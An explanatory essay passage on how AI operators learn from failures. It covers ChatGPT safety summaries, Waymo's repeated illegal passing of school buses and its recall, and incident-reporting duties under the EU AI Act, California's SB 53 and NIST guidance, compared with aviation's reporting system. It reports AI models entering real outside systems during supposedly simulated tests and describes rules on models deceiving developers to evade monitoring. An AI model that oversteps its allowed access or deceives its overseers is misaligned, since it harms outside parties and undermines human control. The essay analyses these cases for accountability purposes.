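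In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries. A model writes these short notes about worrying things a user has said, and ChatGPT can consult them in later conversations. If someone describes hatred of a classmate on Monday and asks about the school's timetable on Thursday, the note may lead ChatGPT to treat the second request with more caution. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

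The company tested the changes on conversations designed to resemble dangerous situations. In long single conversations involving harm to others, safe responses improved by 16%. Across several conversations, they improved by 52% on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so the gains are hard to judge. For example, a relative rise of 16% would take a model from 50 safe responses in 100 to 58. The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and an inaccurate note could make ChatGPT suspicious of a harmless user.

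These tests measure how ChatGPT replies, not whether a reviewer sees the conversation or anyone calls the police. A summary written for one account would presumably be useless on another unless OpenAI knew that both belonged to the same person, which it failed to discover here.

Evidence about warnings to people outside the company is less encouraging. Since autumn 2025, parents who link their account to their child's may receive an alert if software and human reviewers detect acute distress. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered an outside report in October that found failures in these alerts. In November a campaign group that had posed as children in crisis said ChatGPT failed to notify the parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). This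 is indirect evidence about police referrals, because the simulated users were in distress and not threatening others, but both kinds of warning require software to flag a conversation and a person to act on it in time.

To find out whether its new criteria work, OpenAI would need to know what happened after each decision, but its records, like a lender's, are incomplete. When reviewers ban a user without referring them to the police, the company usually hears nothing more unless the person appears in the news. It can therefore learn about its worst omissions, but not about the many cases in which not referring someone was right. If the police reported back on referrals, OpenAI could count how many identified a real threat and how many sent officers to someone who posed none, such as a frightened teenager or a novelist. Its April and May announcements don't include these figures or the number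 of referrals it has made.

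## Waymo and stopped school buses: reports, a recall and repeated violations

OpenAI seldom hears what happens after it decides not to call the police about a user. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, gets much better evidence about one kind of mistake, because every school bus in Austin, Texas, has cameras that record vehicles passing it illegally. The school district reports these violations on behalf of the children getting on and off, who are affected by Waymo's cars but never chose to deal with the company. By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Waymo had changed its software and filed a recall by then, but the violations continued.

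### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

A US school bus flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign while children board or leave. On a two-lane road without a median, every state requires traffic in both directions to stop, according to Education Week (2026).

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that a local television station showed a video of the incident. Waymo said that the bus had blocked a driveway and that the bus's lights were not visible to the car, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

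The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry on October 17. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident, which the agency learned about from the media. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very probably been others.

Austin's school district was recording Waymo cars that illegally passed its stopped school buses and sending the company the tickets. In a November 20 letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district's lawyers reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or 1.5 a week. Five had happened after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one of them, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed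 in front of the bus was still in the road.

The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo declined, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025).

NHTSA had also seen the letter. In a November 24 email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it would stop driving at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall. On December 3, NHTSA sent a formal list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) and threatened fines of up to $139 million if Waymo failed to respond. Two days later Waymo announced a voluntary recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its recent updates had already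 solved the problem and still refused to suspend service.

The school district had more influence over Waymo than Allan Brooks had over OpenAI when he sent the company excerpts from his conversations and received advice about the thumbs-down button. The district had video of each violation, lawyers to write its letters and a regulator that could require Waymo to answer. A parent who saw a Waymo car pass a stopped school bus in a town without cameras would have had little more influence than Brooks.

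### Why the cars drove on

Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA on December 10. The company's software includes features that keep its cars from blocking vehicles with priority, such as public buses and school buses. On August 20, Waymo released a version that used a different method to predict what other road users would do next, and by mid-September it had installed it widely.

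With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the road, even though the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The features for giving way had not caused this behaviour before the predictions changed. Similarly, each change in OpenAI's flattering update had looked harmless when tested alone.

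Waymo's own monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. In October its engineers investigated why its cars were passing more buses, found the cause and wrote a correction that prioritizes staying still for a school bus over getting out of the way. A safety committee decided on October 30 to release it without waiting for the next regular update. Waymo installed it on all affected cars between November 5 and 17, finishing eight weeks after the first known case.

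A company can carry out a software recall by updating the cars, without anyone returning them. Waymo owned all 3,067 affected vehicles and had updated every one before it filed. A recall can also come before the repair. Carscoops reported in November 2026 that Waymo had issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of which had no fix yet. In the school bus case, the filing put the cause and the completion date on public record, so the regulator could later check whether the fix had worked. General AI laws, which the next section covers, have only begun to require anything similar.

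Violations might continue even if the correction worked as intended. In the filing, Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all between September 25 and November 14. Austin alone had counted 19 violations by November 20. Unless Waymo had missed some links, at least seven of those had a different cause, which this correction might not affect. The release also included other improvements to the cars' behaviour around school buses, which Waymo did not describe.

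### A test in a parking lot and a wrong answer from Michigan

In early December the district offered to help. Kris Hafezizadeh, its head of transportation, told School Transportation News that he had provided a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Waymo brought two cars, and the test lasted four hours. In a statement to Fox 7 Austin, Waymo called the test a "collaborative data collection" on light patterns and conditions and said its cars had improved materially since the software update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*).

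Operators rarely get this kind of help from the people their systems affect. The district could offer real buses with different lights, which are more useful to engineers than a ticket. But Hafezizadeh said Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterwards. Education Week reported that on December 19, a Waymo car drove through the opposing lane past a bus as a child prepared to cross the street to board it.

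The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives the clearest account of a later violation in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of January 12, a Waymo car with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on East Oltorf Street in Austin. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to the company's remote assistance staff, who advise cars that cannot resolve a situation alone.

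An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

A remote worker's wrong answer, not the recalled fault, led to this violation. The software had stopped the car and sent the worker the right question. Waymo could respond by giving remote staff a better view of the bus, requiring a second person to confirm a "no", or keeping the car still whenever its cameras detect a stop arm. If the company also trains its software on these answers, it would need to correct this one first, or the software could learn to ignore a real signal.

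In its December questions, NHTSA asked Waymo what part remote staff play in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. A Senate investigation has now raised concerns about how driverless car companies use remote staff more broadly, according to School Bus Fleet.

The NTSB later added a March 25 violation to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The agency has not yet determined a probable cause for any of the incidents. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

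### The regulator asks whether the fix worked

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its first inquiry and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, nearly three quarters of the company's fleet (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). The query will assess whether the recall fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo reported the fix complete.

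Waymo replied that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny quotes the statement in *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) but says it could not verify the claim about citations.

In a recall query, the regulator asks questions but has not found that the fix failed. The query can lead it to demand a new or wider recall.

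NHTSA has kept its total confidential, and the public figures do not match its description. Austin counted 19 violations by November 20, 2025, and only five more by mid-January, so most of the city's known cases came before the fix or within days of it. The majority NHTSA described therefore probably depends on incidents from elsewhere or from Waymo's own records. The agency had asked Waymo for every incident it knew of, including those that never led to a ticket.

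### Counting violations per encounter

Even an exact count of incidents would not settle whether the fix worked. A remedy check should divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities to commit one:

violation rate = illegal passes / encounters with a stopped school bus

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet meets 2,000 stopped school buses a week before a software fix. It passes 40 illegally in the ten school weeks before the fix and 80 in the 20 school weeks after it. Two thirds of the violations come after the fix, but whether the violation rate fell depends on how much the fleet grew. The table shows the rate if the fleet quadrupled in the meantime and if it stayed the same size.

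| Period | Encounters | Violations | Violations per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20,000 | 40 | 2.0 |
| After the fix, fleet four times as large | 160,000 | 80 | 0.5 |
| After the fix, fleet the same size | 40,000 | 80 | 2.0 |

The fix cuts the violation rate by 75% in the larger fleet but has no effect in the unchanged fleet, where violations rise only because the second period is twice as long. NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is consistent with both cases.

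However, the risk to children at bus stops depends on the total number of violations, not the average rate per encounter. In the larger fleet, there are still four violations a week despite the much better software. Waymo reportedly plans to expand its fleet about fivefold, to 20,000 cars. If each car met buses as often as it does now, Waymo would need to cut the violation rate by 80% just to keep the number of violations from rising.

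In December 2025, NHTSA requested the figures needed for a proper check, including how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version a car was running during each incident. Waymo took 12 days to update the fleet, so some of the five violations that Austin counted after November 5 may have involved cars still running the old software. Comparing violations by date would wrongly count those against the new version.

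The definition of a violation also has to stay the same. NHTSA counts a car that passes while the bus is just beginning to extend its stop arm, but a school district might not ticket it. Public counts for Atlanta already differ, with six violations in Claims Journal and nine in Education Week. Waymo should sort the violations by cause. If the fault behind the recall disappeared but remote staff made more mistakes, the overall rate might not change, even though the company would need a different remedy.

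A short test without errors proves little about a rare fault. If the true violation rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent encounters without a violation is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which for a small *p* falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. Waymo would therefore need about 1,500 encounters without a violation to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 2 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to be reasonably confident that it is below 1 in 10,000. Even 100 error-free trials by the two cars in the Austin parking lot would have ruled out only rates above about 3%. The session could help engineers understand the lights on different buses, but it was far too small to confirm a fix.

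Austin's public count of violations by Waymo's cars rose from 19 to 24 in the eight weeks after November 20. If schools were closed for about three of those weeks, over Thanksgiving and Christmas, the cars committed about one violation per school week, down from 1.5. At the old rate, they would have committed seven or eight in five school weeks. Even if the rate had not changed, there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of any improvement.

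The months since March are more informative. According to Waymo, by early November 2026 its cars had gone roughly 20 school weeks without a citation. Even one violation a week in Austin alone should have produced about 20 citations. If Austin's cameras were still working and Waymo was still driving near its school buses, luck cannot explain the difference. Waymo and NHTSA could therefore both be right. The November 2025 fix may have been inadequate, and changes made by the following spring may have worked. But a district without cameras sends no tickets, so the lack of citations is weak evidence about other cities.

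### What an 82% lower crash rate leaves out

Waymo has a strong overall safety record. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June that year and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. Waymo also told Fox 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

Waymo's figures suggest that more people might have been hurt if it had parked its cars for eight hours every school day, as the district demanded, and its passengers had taken human-driven cars instead. The company also reported no collisions from the recalled fault and said the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding people kept working as they passed a bus. A Waymo car passing a bus may well be less dangerous than a driver looking at a phone.

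But an average over all driving can hide a fault in a rare situation. Suppose human drivers would have 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have 180, which is 82% fewer. If passing school buses then caused two more crashes, each injuring a child, the total would be 182 and the reduction would still round to 82%. Waymo also had options short of parking the fleet at school times, such as routing its cars away from bus stops, though in their published letters and statements neither side discussed how practical that would have been.

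Waymo's claim to Axios that its cars were now better than human drivers around stopped school buses is harder to assess. Its safety board also considered how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall. School transport officials estimate 42 million illegal passes a year nationwide, and when Waymo's count stood at 19, Austin had mailed more than 6,700 tickets since August, according to NewsNation. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so determining who is more likely to stop would also require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

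Human drivers learn from tickets individually. School Transportation News reports that annual violations in Austin fell from at least 10,000 to a little over 7,000 after the cameras arrived, with fewer repeat offenders. Because Waymo's cars share software, the district's 19 tickets in effect went to one driver. Waymo can correct its whole fleet with one update, but until it does, every car running the same software can repeat the same mistake.

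On November 11, 2026, days after NHTSA opened its query, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. The state acted after several of the cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets.

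Unless the same fault had returned, a second pause would not show that an earlier remedy had failed. In both the freeway incidents and the school bus violations, a car drove on after people had temporarily closed a normally open road, but the software faults may be unrelated. If they are related, correcting the behaviour at school buses and then at construction sites would be what Argyris called single-loop learning, and Waymo would do better to ask why its cars give too little weight to temporary orders to stop. When freeway rides resume, Waymo could publish how many closures its cars meet and how many they enter.

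## Laws that oblige companies to monitor, report and correct

US vehicle law allowed NHTSA to demand Waymo's records and to ask whether its recall had worked. Companies that sell other kinds of AI have mostly decided for themselves what to monitor and whom to tell. The EU's AI Act will require them to collect evidence, report serious incidents and correct faults, but legislators have postponed much of it. California already requires developers of the largest models to report certain incidents, and New York is about to do the same.

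### What applies in the EU, and when

The Act's main monitoring duties cover high-risk systems. These include AI for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices (Annex I). The provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the business or public body that uses it. Much of the Act depends on providers and deployers sharing information with each other.

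In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which gives companies more time because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
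| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, including hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

It is unclear whether the duties to monitor high-risk systems (Article 72) and to report serious incidents (Article 73) already apply. The amendment postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules on correcting faults, on deployers and on systems that keep learning. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, therefore lists both duties as in force since August 2026 for AI in regulated products. *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for incident reports.

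However, the postponed sections also contain the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention high-risk systems among the rules enforced since August 2026. Articles 72 and 73 therefore probably have little to apply to until the postponed sections take effect.

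A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding products that are already in use, but it could also discourage repairs. A provider that redesigns an old system to remove an unfair ranking takes on all the new duties, which a competitor can avoid by leaving the same fault alone.

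In summer 2026, several member states had yet to appoint the authorities needed to receive reports, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a commentary by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The Commission had also not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was originally due in August 2025.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission can already enforce this duty. However, providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes.

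### A hiring system that rejects qualified applicants

Suppose that in January 2028 a software company launches a program that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain uses it to decide whom to interview. The program garbles CVs laid out in two columns, and it marks down anyone with a gap of more than a year in their work history. Both faults lead the chain to reject qualified people, but the second mainly affects women who have taken time off to raise children.

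One of the rejected applicants is a bookkeeper who spent two years at home with her son. Article 26 of the amended Act requires the chain to tell applicants that it uses such a system (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the rejection affects her significantly, she can ask the chain to explain the program's role and the main elements of the decision (Article 86). She can also complain to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act (Article 85). The authority must take her complaint into account in its work, but none of these articles entitles her to a new decision.

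The chain must monitor the program according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information. On March 1 a recruiter notices that the program rejects nearly everyone with a career gap, and finds several good candidates among those rejected. If the chain has reason to think the program puts people's fundamental rights at risk, it must inform the provider and the authority and stop using the program.

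Whether the provider also has to file an incident report depends on the kind of harm. The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The career-gap fault could qualify under the third point, because it may be indirect sex discrimination. The fault with two-column CVs probably does not qualify at all, even if more people miss out on an interview because of it. The provider should find this second fault through its ordinary monitoring.

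A provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it, and no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add the rest later.

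The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission and, in a case like this one, inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights, which may know of similar complaints. If the program runs on a general-purpose model that the same company developed, the report goes to the AI Office instead.

### Finding the cause and correcting it

After reporting, the provider has to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. A company that retrained its hiring program every few hours, as Cursor does with its coding model, would need to save the faulty checkpoint before the next update replaced it. Providers and deployers must generally keep a system's logs for at least six months, but a pattern of discrimination might take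 a year to become clear, and the logs could be deleted by then.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. A single employer may not have enough evidence to notice a fault. If 50 employers use the same hiring program and each wrongly rejects six people with career gaps in a year, each may see six unlucky decisions, while the provider could see all 300. But Article 72 provides only that deployers "may" supply this data, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant", so the provider would do well to specify in its contracts what they must send.

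If the provider has reason to think its program breaks the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the program immediately. The provider must also inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers, so the other 49 employers should hear about the fault. The bookkeeper might not hear about it, because the articles on monitoring and correction do not require anyone to tell rejected applicants that the program was faulty, or to reconsider them.

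The Act also does not separately require providers to check whether a correction worked. Monitoring continues after a correction and is supposed to let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies. An authority can demand documents that demonstrate compliance. Where the AI Office has found a breach, the provider must describe the measures it has taken, but such a description is weaker evidence than a measurement of their effect.

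For the hiring program, the chain could give recruiters random samples of rejected applications, without the program's rankings, and ask them which applicants were qualified. Suppose they find 60 qualified people among 400 rejected applicants with career gaps (15%), and 12 among 400 without gaps (3%). If the 60 falls to 14 after the correction, the fault has largely gone. If it falls only to 40, the provider has taken corrective action, but qualified people are still more than three times as common among rejected applicants with career gaps as among those without.

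### When the system learns from its own rejections

The provider might also retrain the program on the chain's hiring decisions. The chain rarely interviews people with career gaps because the program ranks them low, so few of them appear among the successful applicants in the new data. The retrained program would then treat a gap as a predictor of rejection. The policing model of Ensign and colleagues has the same kind of self-reinforcing loop, because patrols determine which crimes enter the records.

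Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn after its release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs. The provider must also address any feedback loop that remains. One way to do this would be for the chain to interview a small random selection of low-ranked applicants, which would provide evidence about people the program would otherwise have excluded.

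The wording may leave a gap. A provider that retrains its system in-house and releases a new version every year could argue that the system does not "continue to learn" once it is on the market. The feedback loop would work the same way, only more slowly. The general duties to monitor the system and correct its faults would still apply.

### California, New York and NIST

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, so it would not affect most hiring software. These developers must report four types of "critical safety incident":

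- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

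The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These rules concern dangerous models rather than dangerous users, so they would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker.

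Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, but this would not have helped Allan Brooks, because psychological harm to one user does not meet the definition.

Reports made under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, but from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The law largely leaves them to decide how to investigate and fix problems.

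SB 53 goes further than the EU rules in one respect. These large developers must give employees a way to raise serious safety concerns anonymously. They must also send the person who raised a concern monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken, whereas hospital staff and chatbot users who report problems often get no reply.

As of early December 2026, New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. The state will therefore learn of incidents sooner, but probably with less information about their causes.

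NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary but covers more of the feedback loop. It recommends that organisations let users and affected communities report problems and appeal against a system's outputs, and that they use this feedback when evaluating the system. It also recommends planning how to respond to incidents, telling affected communities about them, and recording whether performance has improved. However, Frik and colleagues found little concrete guidance, in either regulations or standards, on how to collect and process users' feedback, so a company could adopt NIST's recommendations and still place its report button where few users would find it, such as in a settings menu.

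| Step | EU rules for high-risk systems | SB 53 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect and analyse evidence from use | Required | Left largely to the developer's own framework | Recommended |
| Report incidents to an authority | Within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No set deadline |
| Correct the fault | Required | Left largely to the developer's own framework | Recommended |
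| Show that the correction worked | If an authority asks for proof of compliance | Not required | Recommended |
| Reply to the person who reported it | Not required for members of the public | Monthly updates for employees of large developers | Recommends informing affected communities |

### Whether one company's disclosure taught the others

A report can also help companies that have not yet had the same accident. In summer 2026, several AI developers disclosed incidents similar enough to test this.

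*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic made its first disclosure on July 30. An incident at OpenAI was also public by July 31, when senior European Commission officials responded to both companies' cases. They said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

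Meta then confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, as CNN reported in August. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

This sequence does not show whether the early disclosures helped, because a company may announce an incident long after it happened. If Meta's and Google's models had already entered the outside systems by July 30, Anthropic's warning came too late to prevent the intrusions. It could still have helped by prompting both companies to search their old logs and find them. If an intrusion happened several weeks after July 30, the company involved had a public warning and failed to act on it effectively. Telling these possibilities apart would require each company to publish when the intrusion happened, when staff discovered it, and what they checked after hearing about the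 other incidents.

Anthropic's account at least contained something its competitors could use. A company can check whether its test environment is really closed, and can stop relying on telling a model that everything in it is simulated. Neither step requires access to Claude or Anthropic's trade secrets.

Other developers might not have learned this lesson from mandatory reports. Under SB 53, an intrusion that injures nobody would usually have to be reported only if it caused catastrophic harm or involved the kind of deception the law describes, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. Even if one of those cases had been reportable, other developers would have seen only the anonymised annual summary.

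The position in the EU is less clear. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the OpenAI incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that the Act exempts testing models before release, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. A test that was meant to be a simulation but reached real companies does not clearly fall into either category.

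The Commission is now looking into such cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on them in October, and Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. An authority that receives reports from several companies could notice a shared mistake and warn the rest, but Article 73 does not require it to. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives the article's aims as detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust. Early detection might help other companies avoid the same incident, but that is not a stated aim.

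### Aviation's confidential reports

Aviation once had a similar problem. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington struck a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own crews, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

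The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a programme the next year for reporting such near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report describing what happened. NASA's analysts, all experienced aviation professionals, read it and may call the person for details. They then remove identifying information, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add reports to a public database. In return, the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

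A similar system could have let AI developers quickly warn each other about misconfigured tests. It would also cover near misses, which the EU AI Act does not require companies to report.

Some parts of the aviation reporting system would be hard to copy for AI. Removing a name can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and a description of the model or test could identify the company. Employees may also need their employer's logs to explain what went wrong, and the employer may regard those logs as trade secrets. Pilots at different airlines fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, so a warning about the approach to one airport is useful to all of them. A fault in one company's AI model may not exist in another's, although different companies can easily make the same mistake in how they run tests.

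Voluntary reports also would not show whether a remedy had worked. If reports about an airport fall by half, the hazard may be gone or pilots may have stopped reporting it. NASA warns users of its database not to treat the number of reports as a measure of how often something happens.

### Paperwork and candour

One objection to mandatory reporting is that companies will file reports without learning from them. Hospitals' experience with thin reports and rigid timelines partly supports this. For example, an AI provider with 15 days to report could blame "unusual input data", retrain the model and submit the form.

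The EU rules partly guard against this by allowing an incomplete first report and setting no fixed deadline for the investigation. Without a duty to report, the supermarket chain might quietly switch to another program, and the provider would go on selling the faulty one to others. But reporting a fault doesn't ensure that the provider learns from it. To check, an authority would have to return months later and ask for figures such as the share of qualified people among rejected applicants.

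Under the July amendment, the Commission no longer has to impose a standard template for monitoring plans. By September 2027, it will instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template. Providers can then design plans that suit their products, but authorities may find it harder to compare two hiring programs if one provider counts wrongful rejections and the other counts complaints.

Another objection is that liability discourages honesty. If a provider reports a "reasonable likelihood" that its program discriminated, a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that report against the provider. The provider's own lawyers may therefore advise engineers not to put conclusions about causes in writing, although engineers need those conclusions to prevent the next incident.

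The Act limits this problem by requiring authorities to keep the information they receive confidential, with some exceptions. It also sets a final reporting deadline that runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident, so the provider cannot delay its report indefinitely by not determining the cause. EU whistleblower law protects employees who report breaches of the Act. Despite these protections, a report could still end up in court, and a company that fears a large claim may describe the incident as vaguely as it can.

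Aviation's waiver goes further, but the FAA waives only a penalty it would itself impose. An AI regulator that promised a provider immunity from lawsuits would take away the bookkeeper's claim for compensation. Legislators could instead follow aviation's distinction between accidents and near misses. Companies would remain fully liable for harm, but a voluntary report of a near miss to a neutral body could not be used to fine the company that sent it. If a developer found that its test network was open to the internet before any model had used the connection, it could then warn its competitors the same week.
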